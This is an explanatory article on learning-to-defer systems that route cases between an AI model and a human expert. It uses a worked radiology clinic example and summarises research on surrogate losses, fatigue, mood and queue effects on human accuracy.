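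Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* for a model that always gives the most probable diagnosis. In the clinic, the rule defers only the unusual cases, and the system gets 665 + 170 + 60 = 895 right, or 89.5%, which is three percentage points better than the model alone.

The gate has no information about how ill a patient looks. It can learn only that, on certain kinds of images, a person who also sees the patient tends to do better than the model. The rule therefore accounts for what she sees in the patient only on average, through her record on similar images.

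### A loss that a program can minimise

To learn the rule from data, a program needs a measure of how badly a gate and a model perform together. Let r be 1 if the gate defers a case and 0 if it does not. The combined loss is the average over all cases of

(1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × [person wrong],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For the gate that defers only the unusual cases, the mistakes are 35 + 30 + 40 = 105, so the loss is 0.105.

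Programs usually learn by making small changes to their parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This loss gives them no such direction, because a small change usually alters none of the answers, and when it does alter one, the loss jumps. Other ways of searching can be very slow. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studied models and gates that each divide the cases with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. It proved that even when some model and gate together make no mistakes, no fast algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin flip. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problems, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

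Designers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss whose lowest point gives the same decisions. In Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, the program gives each X-ray three scores, one for pneumonia, one for no pneumonia and one for "defer". A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all three exponentials. The loss on a case is

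−log(share of the true diagnosis) − [person right] × log(share of "defer").

The gate defers when "defer" has the largest share.

To see why this leads to the ideal rule, consider many cases with the same recorded data. On average, each diagnosis enters the loss with a weight equal to its probability, and "defer" enters with a weight equal to the person's chance of being right. Because the shares must add up to 1, the average loss is lowest when each share is proportional to its weight. The weights of the diagnoses add up to 1, which gives

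share of a diagnosis = P(diagnosis | x) / (1 + P(person right | x)),

share of "defer" = P(person right | x) / (1 + P(person right | x)).

The shares have the same denominator, so comparing them is equivalent to comparing the probabilities. If every case in a group has that group's average chances, the clinic's shares are as follows.

| Group | Likelier diagnosis | Other diagnosis | "Defer" | Who decides |
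|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 | Model |
| Unusual | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.46 | Radiologist |
| Ambiguous | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.35 | Model |

This guarantee, known as consistency, assumes unlimited data and a program that can represent any pattern. It can fail for a simple program. When the person is right, the softmax surrogate still penalises the program for not learning the diagnosis, even on a case it defers. Mozannar and colleagues therefore proposed a different loss,

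−2 × log(share of the true diagnosis + [person right] × share of "defer"),

which lets the program either learn such a case or leave it to the person. If a faultless straight-line pair exists, the lowest point of this loss finds it. They could not establish whether the loss also has the older guarantee. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presents losses that have both.

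A good loss function does not make up for scarce data. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' simulations, the best possible pair of model and gate had an error of 7.5%. With 1,000 training cases, an exact but slow solver reached 11.2%, their new loss 17.8%, and the best earlier method 21.4%. A clinic with 1,000 log entries should also expect to fall short of the best possible pair.

### Three kinds of gate

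The simplest gate uses only the model's confidence and defers every case below a threshold. It needs a record of the person's judgements only to set the threshold. However, cases that are hard for the model may be even harder for the person. The clinic's model is 70% confident on the unusual cases and 60% confident on the ambiguous ones, so any threshold high enough to defer the unusual cases also defers the ambiguous ones. The radiologist does worse than the model on the ambiguous cases, and the system gets 665 + 170 + 55 = 890 cases right, or 89.0%. No confidence threshold can reach the 89.5% that would come from deferring only the unusual cases.

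Another kind of gate, which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the model's confidence with a prediction of human error. The clinic trains a second program on its log to estimate how likely the radiologist is to be right on each image, and defers to the radiologist when that estimate is higher than the model's confidence. If the estimates are accurate, this gate defers only the unusual cases and reaches 89.5%.

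Accurate estimates take many cases. If the two sets of errors are independent, the 15-point difference on the 200 unusual cases has a standard error of about 4 points, so the clinic can be fairly sure of it. The 5-point difference on the 100 ambiguous cases has a standard error of about 7 points, so the clinic could easily and wrongly conclude that the radiologist is better on them. That mistake would mean only five fewer correct answers in 1,000 cases. The gate is most likely to choose wrongly when the person and the model are almost equally accurate, and a wrong choice then makes little difference.

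Joint training fits the model and the gate together, so that the model can concentrate on cases the person finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of two groups of patients and a model that can draw only one straight line. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and may fit neither. If the expert already handles the larger group well, it is better for the model to fit only the smaller one. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat a comparison of confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only with a version of the loss that ignored the diagnosis whenever the expert was right. Otherwise the two methods performed about equally.

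A jointly trained model can do worse than an ordinary one when it is used without the person. Suppose joint training raised the clinic's model to 96% on routine cases and 63% on ambiguous ones, but lowered it to 50% on the unusual cases it no longer has to decide. With the radiologist, the system would get 672 + 170 + 63 = 905 of 1,000 cases right, or 90.5%. If she were ill, the model alone would get 83.5%, three percentage points less than the ordinary model. To address this problem, Mozannar and colleagues add an adjustable amount of ordinary training on all the cases.

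The advantage of joint training looks smaller outside simulations designed to show it. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by online workers, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% for a method that compares confidences. But it deferred to a person on about 48% of the photographs, against about 21% for the other method, so part of the gain came from more human work. On offensive tweets with a simulated expert, the figures were 92.9% and 92.4%. Joint training had a clear advantage when data were scarce, because it needs one network and the other method needs two. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the ten categories, it scored 70.1% against 62.3%.

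Often the clinic will have bought a model it can't retrain. It can still train a gate around that model, as *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) does with predictors that are already fitted. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) doesn't train a gate at all. It measures the model's uncertainty, then uses a small set of past answers to choose the expert best suited to the case. When data were limited, this matched or beat learned gates with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. For a clinic with 1,000 entries and a purchased model, comparing confidences within a few broad groups is a sensible start.

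Any gate can distribute mistakes unfairly, even when the person it defers to is fair. In the tweet experiment, the model alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 0.226 higher than other harmless tweets. The simulated expert's gap was 0.03, but the system that compared confidences had a gap of 0.449, almost twice the model's. The clinic should therefore measure error rates by group for the whole system, because it can't infer them from the separate rates of the model and the radiologist.

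### Coverage and the cost of deferral

So far the rule has treated the radiologist's time as free. If c is the cost of one reading, measured in mistakes, the gate should

defer when P(person right | x) − P(model right | x) > c.

On the unusual cases the difference is 0.15, so the clinic avoids one mistake for about every seven readings. If the clinic would accept up to ten readings to avoid a mistake, c is 0.1 and the gate should defer. If it would accept only five, c is 0.2 and the model should decide every case.

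Some mistakes can count more than others. If a missed illness is five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the radiologist's answers reduce the total loss on the unusual cases from 140 to 90, by the earlier calculation of decision value. This is a reduction of 0.25 per reading, so deferral is worthwhile even when c is 0.2.

A clinic may instead have a fixed number of readings available, which sets a minimum coverage. If the radiologist has time to read 100 of the 1,000 cases, the model must decide at least 900, a coverage of 90%. A gate based on confidence sends the radiologist the 100 cases on which the model is least confident, while a gate that compares the model with the radiologist sends those where the radiologist would improve most on the model.

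| Readings available | Minimum coverage | Accuracy, confidence alone | Accuracy, comparing with human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| 200 | 80% | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| 300 | 70% | 89.0% | 89.5% |

With 100 readings, the gate based on confidence sends the radiologist exactly the ambiguous cases, and the clinic does worse than it would without her. The two gates differ by two points when readings are scarce, but by only half a point when they are plentiful.

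A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how many cases are already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) add to the penalty for deferral the delay that one more case imposes on later ones. If the total penalty is 0.1 with an empty queue and 0.2 with a long one, the clinic's gate should defer an unusual case when the queue is empty but leave it to the model when the queue is long.

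They also deal with a gate that learns only from the cases it defers. If the model's first few answers at some level of confidence are right by luck, the gate may stop deferring such cases and never collect the data that would correct its estimate. Their method uses a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, near the bottom of the range supported by the evidence, so the gate defers more while there is little evidence. The method assumes that the expert is always right, so the clinic would have to use the result of a later test in place of the expert's answer.

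The person's accuracy also depends on the information that comes with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and a source of information for that expert, each with its own fee. A written history might be worth retrieving for one radiologist but not for another who would make little use of it.

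### New and unreliable experts

A gate that has learned one radiologist's strengths may be wrong about her replacement. Fifty readings from the new radiologist would include about 35 routine cases, 10 unusual ones and 5 ambiguous ones. If her accuracy on unusual cases is 85%, an estimate from ten of them has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so ten cases are too few to show that she is more accurate than the model, which gets 70% of them right.

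One solution is to use evidence from other people. Tailor and colleagues (2024) used meta-learning, which trains a gate on many experts so that it can adapt to one who was not in its training data. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of answers each expert must supply by using a few of them to generate the expert's likely answers on other images. With about 50 real labels per expert, the system performed nearly as well as one that had all of them, even for new experts. But the method assumes that a person judges similar images alike. If the new radiologist is noisy, the program will repeat random errors from her first 50 readings in hundreds of generated ones. A noise audit would be a useful check before the clinic relies on such a method.

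The ideal rule already covers experts who are often wrong, because it never defers to someone who is less likely than the model to be right. The difficulty is identifying those experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a system that learns this while it is running. One experiment used three simulated experts built from real annotators' labels, each knowledgeable about only four of ten categories. The system learned to send images towards suitable experts, and those it consulted were right much more often than those a simpler gate picked at random. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) instead presents a system that learns to correct the expert's answer after deferring, so it does not have to accept the reply as given.

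More experts can make a gate worse, even if all of them are good. Suppose the clinic adds a "defer" score for each of ten radiologists, each right on 85% of unusual cases. The softmax shares become 0.07 for the more likely diagnosis, 0.03 for the other and 0.09 for each radiologist. The ranking is still correct, but when all ten radiologists are right about a case, the loss contains ten terms that reward deferral and only one that rewards the diagnosis. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) shows that the model can then learn its own task poorly, and proposes rewarding only one correct expert per case.

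Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found a flaw in that remedy. Training lowers the scores of other experts who were also right, so an expert with a small early lead can crowd out a specialist whose skill matters on rare cases. Their loss trains the model to estimate the diagnosis and each expert's chance of being right separately, so these estimates don't have to share a total of 1. On photographs of clothing, it did better than the softmax surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons.

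### When past treatments mislead the model

Everything above assumes that the clinic can check an answer against a correct diagnosis. A gate for choosing treatments is harder to train because the records show only how each patient did on the treatment they received, not how they would have done on another. If doctors chose treatments for reasons that the records omit, a problem called hidden confounding, the model can learn to rate a worse treatment as better.

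Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 look ill and 100 look well. Doctors treat 80 of those who look ill and 20 of those who look well.

| | Treated, recovered | Untreated, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Look well | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 75 of 100 (75%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

Treatment helps both kinds of patient, but treated patients recover less often in the records, so a model that receives only the records recommends against treatment. The model may also be very confident, because more records of the same kind would reinforce the error. A gate based on its confidence would leave these cases to the model, although a doctor who could see the patients would choose better.

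*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) lists papers on this problem by Gao and Yin and by Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), and Li and colleagues published another in 2026. A cautious gate can calculate how strong a hidden reason would have to be to reverse the model's advice. Here the apparent harm is 7 percentage points, so the gate should defer to the doctor if differences in how ill the patients looked could plausibly account for that much. No one can tell from the records how strong the hidden reason was, so someone has to set a limit from outside knowledge. Deferring to doctors would not help if their unrecorded reasons were poor.

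### A gate tested with human raters

Many experiments on deferral use simulated experts, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a gate with human raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI also searched the web for evidence and rated each sentence, repeating this 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

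The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 participants, recruited online without regard to skill in checking facts, averaged 75.1% individually, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. The gate used the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and the majority vote otherwise, and the combined system was right on 89.3%. The AI decided about 85% of the sentences, and the gate left the other 280 to the majority vote. On those 280, the AI's accuracy was 60.5% and the majority vote's was 71.3%.

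The gate worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and because human accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where that confidence was low. The second condition fails for the clinic's ambiguous cases. The gain may be overstated because the researchers picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI. The human figure also comes from several ratings per sentence, so a single rater would probably have added less.

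The researchers also gave raters help from the AI. With only search results and quoted evidence, the system reached 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm.

In the experiment behind the 89.3%, the raters judged all 1,918 sentences, and the researchers calculated afterwards what the gate would have achieved. A gate in use would send people only the deferred cases, and the calculation assumes that they would judge those cases just as well without seeing the others.

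### A lopsided queue

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Too Much of the Same*, first examining which cases gates defer. They used one gate of each kind: one based on model confidence, one on a comparison with human error, and one on joint training with Mozannar and colleagues' loss. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung, in a set of chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed one. At 90% coverage, the gates deferred about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the pneumothorax cases.

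A model trained on few examples of a class tends to be less confident about that class. To check that rarity was responsible, the researchers removed examples of one class from the training data in three other datasets, retrained everything and looked at the 10% of cases that the gates deferred. In a set of galaxy photographs, the reduced class's share of deferred cases rose from 53% to 91% for the gate based on confidence, from 51% to 90% for the jointly trained gate, and from 46% to 67% for the gate that compared confidence with human error. The share rose from about half to about 90% for all three gates in a set of tweets, and from about 6% to about 30% in a set with ten categories.

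A class can be greatly over-represented in a radiologist's queue and still be a minority of it. If pneumothorax was as rare in the X-rays the gates sorted as in the training images, images showing one would have made up only about 12% to 16% of the queue.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 226 participants each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, after reading that an AI had passed these images to a human. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90% smooth galaxies and a third saw 90% non-smooth. All the images came from the same two pools, and nobody learned whether their answers were right.

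Participants did worse on whichever class made up most of their queue. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced queue but only 62% in the mostly smooth one. For non-smooth galaxies, accuracy inferred from the published averages was about 78% in the balanced queue and 65% in the mostly non-smooth one. People with a lopsided queue did well on its rare class, correctly classifying 86% of the non-smooth galaxies in the mostly smooth queue. But most of their images came from the common class, so their overall accuracy was about 65%, compared with 75% for the balanced group.

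This is the opposite of what happens in airport screening and mammography, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the test-taker's effect explains the difference. Students who have answered "B" several times in a row on a multiple-choice test begin to doubt themselves and change right answers, because they expect the correct answers to be mixed. Participants who expected a mixture of galaxies may likewise have become suspicious of a long run of smooth ones.

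The totals fit this explanation. In the mostly smooth queue, participants answered "non-smooth" for about 51 of the 135 smooth galaxies and 13 of the 15 non-smooth ones. That is about 64 of 150 answers, or 43%, when only 10% of the galaxies were non-smooth. People as accurate on each class as the balanced group would have given that answer about 50 times. The instructions may have encouraged the expectation by showing six examples of each kind.

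The researchers' more direct evidence is weaker. In the lopsided queues, when participants switched from one answer to the other, the switch was less accurate after a longer run of the same answer. But this could happen even if participants' doubt did not grow during a run. In a mostly smooth queue, a long run is usually a run of "smooth", so the switch that ends it is to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong there. After a short run, the switch is more often back to "smooth", which is usually right. Pesenti and colleagues call the evidence for the test-taker's effect inconclusive. The loss of accuracy is better established than its cause. Fatigue does not explain the loss, because accuracy stayed level across the 150 images.

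The participants also weren't experts, and a radiologist who learns her patients' eventual diagnoses may adjust to an unusual queue. Still, the result contradicts the ideal rule's assumption that choices on different cases don't affect one another. If the radiologist's accuracy on the 200 unusual cases fell by 10 points, as overall accuracy did in the galaxy experiment, she would get 150 of them right instead of 170. The system's accuracy would fall from 89.5% to 87.5%, losing two-thirds of the gain from deferral.

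Pesenti and colleagues propose two remedies but tested neither. One is to tell people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. The clinic could tell its radiologist that about 30% of the patients it sends her have pneumonia. She would probably then flag a different share of patients, so the clinic would have to measure the likelihood ratio of her flags again. The other is to build gates that predict how accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Similarly, the gate in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) follows changes in a person's accuracy over time.

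The clinic could also add some unmarked routine X-rays to the queue. This would use some of her readings, but it would make the queue more like ordinary work and keep providing evidence about her accuracy on cases the gate no longer defers. Whichever remedy it chooses, the clinic should replace the 85% in its calculation with her accuracy on the cases the gate sends her.

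## Adjusting for fatigue and emotion

The radiologist's accuracy on the cases the gate sends her can change within a day because she gets tired or something upsets her. A gate could track these changes, but the clinic first needs to know how large they are. The clinic also has to be careful about discounting her judgment when she has a strong feeling, because the feeling sometimes means she has noticed something.

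### Feelings about the case and feelings from elsewhere

Alarm at a patient's colour can carry private information about that patient, while anger left over from a quarrel is incidental. Alarm also becomes incidental if it lingers when the next patient is assessed. A similar carryover may explain why the less skilled bail judges released fewer defendants in unrelated cases after hearing about a violent crime by someone on release.

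*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2016) quotes a review in which Lerner and colleagues concluded that anger from one situation makes people want to blame someone in another, and that they do not notice this. Asking a radiologist whether her mood affected her reading of a scan is therefore not enough.

The log is more useful because the clinic can use it to test a feeling as it would any other judgement. A feeling about a case should vary from patient to patient and help predict who is ill. An incidental feeling is more likely to shift the clinician's answers for everyone she sees that afternoon.

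Suppose that after a quarrel she still flags 45 of the 60 ill patients in the group at 30% risk, but flags 35 of the 140 well ones instead of her usual 15. The likelihood ratio of her flag falls from 7 to 3, so a flagged patient's risk is 56% instead of 75%. Her flags now lead to 50 mistakes instead of 30. That is still fewer than the 60 the model would make alone, so the clinic should keep using her flags on such days but give them less weight.

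### Football results as a test of mood

A clinic will rarely know about the quarrel. Researchers who study judges have the same problem, so they look for outside events that change people's moods but can't affect the merits of a case. If the cases heard after such an event are otherwise like the rest, any difference in the decisions comes from the event.

Eren and Mocan studied sentencing after football games played by Louisiana State University (LSU), whose team has a large and devoted following in the state. They examined the sentences that 207 judges gave 8,228 young people for first offences between 1996 and 2012, in the working weeks after Saturday games. They used bookmakers' predictions to distinguish unexpected defeats from expected ones. LSU lost 14 games that bookmakers had expected it to win by at least four points. The 781 sentences that judges handed down in the weeks after those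 games were about 35 days longer than they would otherwise have been. The average sentence, in custody or on probation, was 513 days, so the increase was about 7%.

The effect lasted for the working week. Unexpected wins had no clear effect, and neither did losses in games that bookmakers had expected to be close. Unexpected results for other prominent college teams made no difference, nor did LSU's game the following Saturday, which could not yet have affected a judge's mood. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and the alleged offences took place at least two months before the game, so a rise in crime after a defeat can't explain the longer sentences.

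The extra time fell mostly on Black defendants, whose sentences rose by about 46 days, compared with 8 days for white defendants. The increase for white defendants was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the working paper, judges with bachelor's degrees from LSU accounted for the whole effect. In the version published in 2018, Eren and Mocan report only that the effect was larger for defendants who came before these judges. The result also rests on only fourteen games, though it held when they allowed for similarities among decisions made in the same week.

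A much larger study found smaller effects. Chen and Loecher (2025), in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, analysed 1.5 million American decisions spanning three decades. Immigration judges granted asylum 1.4 percentage points more often on the day after their city's professional football team won than on the day after it lost. Federal district judges imposed prison sentences 0.6 percentage points less often after a win, and their probation sentences were 5% longer. Bad weather had the opposite effect to a win.

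Chen and Loecher's findings suggest that the change in decisions comes from the judge, although the moods of lawyers and applicants might contribute. Among district judges, the effect appeared only in those born in the state where they now lived, and a lawyer's mood should not depend on where the judge was born. In asylum cases, the effect fell mostly on applicants without a lawyer.

### Meal breaks and parole

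*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the best-known study of this kind, suggests a far larger effect. It examined parole hearings in Israel, where two food breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*.

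Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges default to the easier decision, which is to deny parole. That explanation depends on later cases being no weaker than earlier ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues repeated their analysis taking these objections into account and still found the pattern.

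Another objection, raised by Glöckner in 2016, is that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge with little time left may avoid starting a case that looks likely to end in one. The last case before the break will then tend to be a refusal and the first case after it a release, even if the judge never tires. Oxera's *Behavioural biases in the judiciary* (2020), a consultancy's review of this research, concludes that the criticisms make the effect look smaller but don't refute it. It also notes that studies that find bias may be easier to publish than studies that don't.

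Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole setting again, using new records. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) examined 804 rulings and found that the chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. The fall remained after they accounted for the lawyer's presence and experience. Eleven other recorded characteristics did not differ between early and late cases. They found little sign that judges aimed for a particular session length, and they report that judges received each file only just before ruling on it, which would make it hard to avoid a long case.

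The new estimate is more believable than a fall to nearly zero, but it isn't independent, since it shares researchers and a setting with the first. It also doesn't identify the cause. Meier and colleagues list mental fatigue, mood and hunger as possibilities, and a judge's position in a session changes all three. They do have evidence that the extra refusals late in a session were harmful rather than usefully cautious, since prisoners who got parole because they appeared earlier were less likely to return to prison.

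### Why a small effect rarely justifies ignoring someone

Suppose that a bad mood affects the clinic's radiologist about as much as a football defeat affects immigration judges, whose decisions shift by 1.4 percentage points. If all the changed decisions shift in the same direction, 14 in 1,000 are different, so her accuracy can fall by at most 1.4 points. On the unusual cases, that would take it from 85% to 83.6%, while the model gets 70% right. Over 200 of these cases, her mood would add at most about three errors to her usual number, and giving the cases to the model would add 30.

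The model would be the better choice on these cases only if her mood lowered her accuracy by more than 15 points. A smaller drop could make the model the better choice only where the two are almost equally good and the choice therefore matters little.

The clinic also couldn't measure such an effect in one person. It would need about 5,200 readings with known outcomes in each mood to detect a drop from 85% to 83.6%. Chen and Loecher could find effects of this size only because they had more than a million decisions by many judges.

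An average can hide larger effects, though. If bad news makes half the judges harsher and half more lenient, the average change may be zero even though many decisions change. The burden can also fall mainly on one group, as it did on Black defendants in Louisiana. An extra 46 days in custody is a serious injustice to the person who serves them, whatever the average effect.

A clinic can guard against fatigue and emotion without ignoring the radiologist's judgement. An incidental feeling that adds 5 points to her probabilities changes the decision only for patients who were already within 5 points of the treatment threshold. The clinic could get a second reading for patients near the threshold, or let her reread their scans the next morning. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges, which would also be a sensible precaution in a reading room.

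### When fatigue should change the gate

Fatigue can have larger effects than a football result. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at a workshop, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. The clinic's radiologist would still outperform the model on the unusual cases after an 11-point fall, but not after a somewhat larger one.

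Suppose she reads the 200 unusual cases in one run, and her accuracy falls from 85% to 65% halfway through.

| Gate | First 100 right | Second 100 right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every case to the model | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Defers every case | 85 | 65 | 150 |
| Defers the first 100, then switches to the model | 85 | 70 | 155 |

Her accuracy averages 75% over the run, which is still better than the model's 70%. A gate that uses only this average will therefore keep deferring to her after she becomes less accurate than the model. Switching to the model at that point prevents five mistakes.

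The gain exists only because her accuracy falls below the model's. If she had fallen from 85% to 75%, she would have made ten more mistakes, but the gate could not have prevented any of them, because she would still have been the better choice on every case. Mou and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The ideal rule has the same form as before, except that the person's chance of being right depends on the time as well as the case. Taking time into account helps only if it changes whether the person or the model is more likely to be right.

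### Counting the cases already read

One way to anticipate fatigue is to count how many cases the person has read. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a gate called FALCON on this idea. It represents a person's accuracy by a curve with two parts. If n is the number of cases she has read and a is the number at which she peaks, her accuracy during the warm-up is

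start + (peak − start) × (n / a)².

After the peak it is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − b))),

where b is the point at which she has lost half the difference between peak and floor, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one set of the paper's example values and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches almost 100% after 10 readings. It is down to 85% after 75 readings and about 72% after 100.

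Only deferred cases add to the count, so each deferral makes the person slightly worse on every later case in the session. The gate therefore has to treat her good readings as a limited supply. The ordinary rule does not account for this limit because it compares the person and the model one case at a time.

Suppose the gate can divide the clinic's 200 unusual cases into two equal kinds, which arrive evenly mixed. When rested, the radiologist gets 95% of the first kind right and 75% of the second, while the model gets 70% of both. After 100 readings, her accuracy on each kind falls by 20 points. The ordinary rule sends her everything at first, so she spends half of her rested readings on cases where she is only 5 points more accurate than the model. Even if the gate then detects her fatigue and sends her only the first kind, the system gets an average of 157.5 cases right. If the gate sends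 her only the first kind from the start, she gets an average of 95 right and the model gets 70 of the rest, for a total of 165.

FALCON learns to plan ahead like this by trial and error on simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct answer. The designer also sets upper and lower limits on the number of cases deferred. When the program defers too many, training raises a penalty on deferral until it defers fewer, and a second penalty pushes it to defer more when it defers too few. For example, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65% of cases to get a coverage of about 40%.

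On each of four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate, averaged over all levels of coverage, than the best of four gates that assume constant human accuracy. A further test on one of these sets varied how quickly people tired, with every gate trained on the relevant pattern. FALCON's lead over the next best gate was 0.8 points when people stayed accurate, 3.8 with ordinary fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

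All the people in these tests were simulated. They followed the kind of curve that FALCON assumes, and their chance of a mistake depended on how many images they had read, not on how hard each image was. For what the paper calls a real-world human study, Zhang and colleagues took a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to simulated readers of colon slides.

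FALCON also assumes that nobody recovers within a session and that every case is equally tiring. Its strategy depends on fatigue coming from the number of cases read. If the radiologist tires because she has been awake since five, saving her readings for later will waste her best hours. The clinic's log records the time and her place in the day's sequence, so the clinic can compare days when she reached her fiftieth case early with days when she reached it late.

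### Learning from time and recent answers

Mou and colleagues built two versions of their gate, EDA-L2D, neither of which assumes a curve. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in a session, so it can learn that the thirtieth case, for instance, is usually a bad time to defer to the person. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current case and whether the person's last checked answer was right.

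The main experiment required people whose accuracy changed during a session. Among 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs, the researchers found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first half and the second, and chose three of them. These three had labelled too few photographs to train a gate, so the researchers simulated experts who followed each worker's accuracy curve. They then replayed the workers' real answers to see whether the gains persisted. The table compares the recurrent version's results with those of an ordinary gate that ignores time.

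| Worker's pattern | Ordinary gate, simulated expert | EDA-L2D, simulated expert | Gain with simulated expert | Gain with real answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect for 120 photographs, then a collapse | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.3 points | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| A sudden lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 2.2 points | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| Improvement, then decline and partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.9 points | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

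The version with a separate score for each position gained between 0.9 and 3.5 points with the same simulated experts.

The replay is a useful check because real people, unlike the simulated experts, find some photographs harder than others. But each curve came from the same 200 answers that the researchers later replayed. The replay therefore shows that the gate can use a pattern it has already been given, not that a worker would repeat the pattern the next day. The three workers were also extreme cases. Fewer than 1% of the 2,571 had a fall of more than 10 points, and the one whose performance collapsed had failed four of ten attention checks.

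Removing the person's recent answers from the gate's inputs lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so nearly all of the gain came from learning when in the session the person tends to do badly. Recent answers helped more when the person departed from their usual pattern. During an unexpected 15-point drop lasting five cases, they added between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The clinic often has to wait for later tests to find out whether a reading was right, and by then the session is over. Even with immediate results, a few answers are weak evidence of whether someone is tired. Suppose the clinic switched to the model whenever the radiologist got 13 or fewer of her last 20 unusual cases right. At any one check, this rule would wrongly remove a rested radiologist about 2% of the time and miss a tired one about 42% of the time. A pattern learned from months of past sessions is a better guide, if she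 has one.

Radiologists' performance does seem to vary with the time of day and week. In a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, the drafts became less like the final reports over the day, with some recovery after lunch that was smaller late in the week. Mou and colleagues used this pattern in a second experiment. They first scaled it to the accuracy of individual radiologists on chest X-rays, which ranged from 69.5% to 88.5%, but the resulting changes were too small to alter the deferral decision during the week. They therefore exaggerated the pattern until accuracy swung between about 50% and 100%, and EDA-L2D then clearly beat the ordinary gate.

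It is fair to call the exaggerated version a stress test, but the result before it matters more for the clinic. A radiologist's fatigue over an ordinary working week may be too small for a gate to do anything about, so the clinic should measure her decline before paying for a system that adapts to it.

### A gate that cannot see recovery

Once a gate stops deferring to someone, it no longer receives data on how accurate that person would have been. Suppose the clinic's gate switches to the model halfway through the run of 200 cases, and the radiologist is back to 85% accuracy the next morning. If the gate never defers to her again, the system will get 15 fewer correct answers on the next 100 unusual cases, three times as many as it gained by switching.

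The recurrent version of EDA-L2D shows how this can happen. When the gate assigns a case to the model, it gets no new answer from the person, so it keeps her last one. If that answer was wrong, the gate's latest evidence about her remains a mistake until it consults her again. The pattern it has learned from typical sessions can lead it to do so, but only if her recovery follows that pattern.

Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to collect evidence. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* includes a method that does this by choosing at random among all its possible actions on a small share of cases. In a clinic, that would sometimes mean issuing a diagnosis that is wrong by the system's own estimate, so the only safe experiment would be to send the radiologist a few extra cases.

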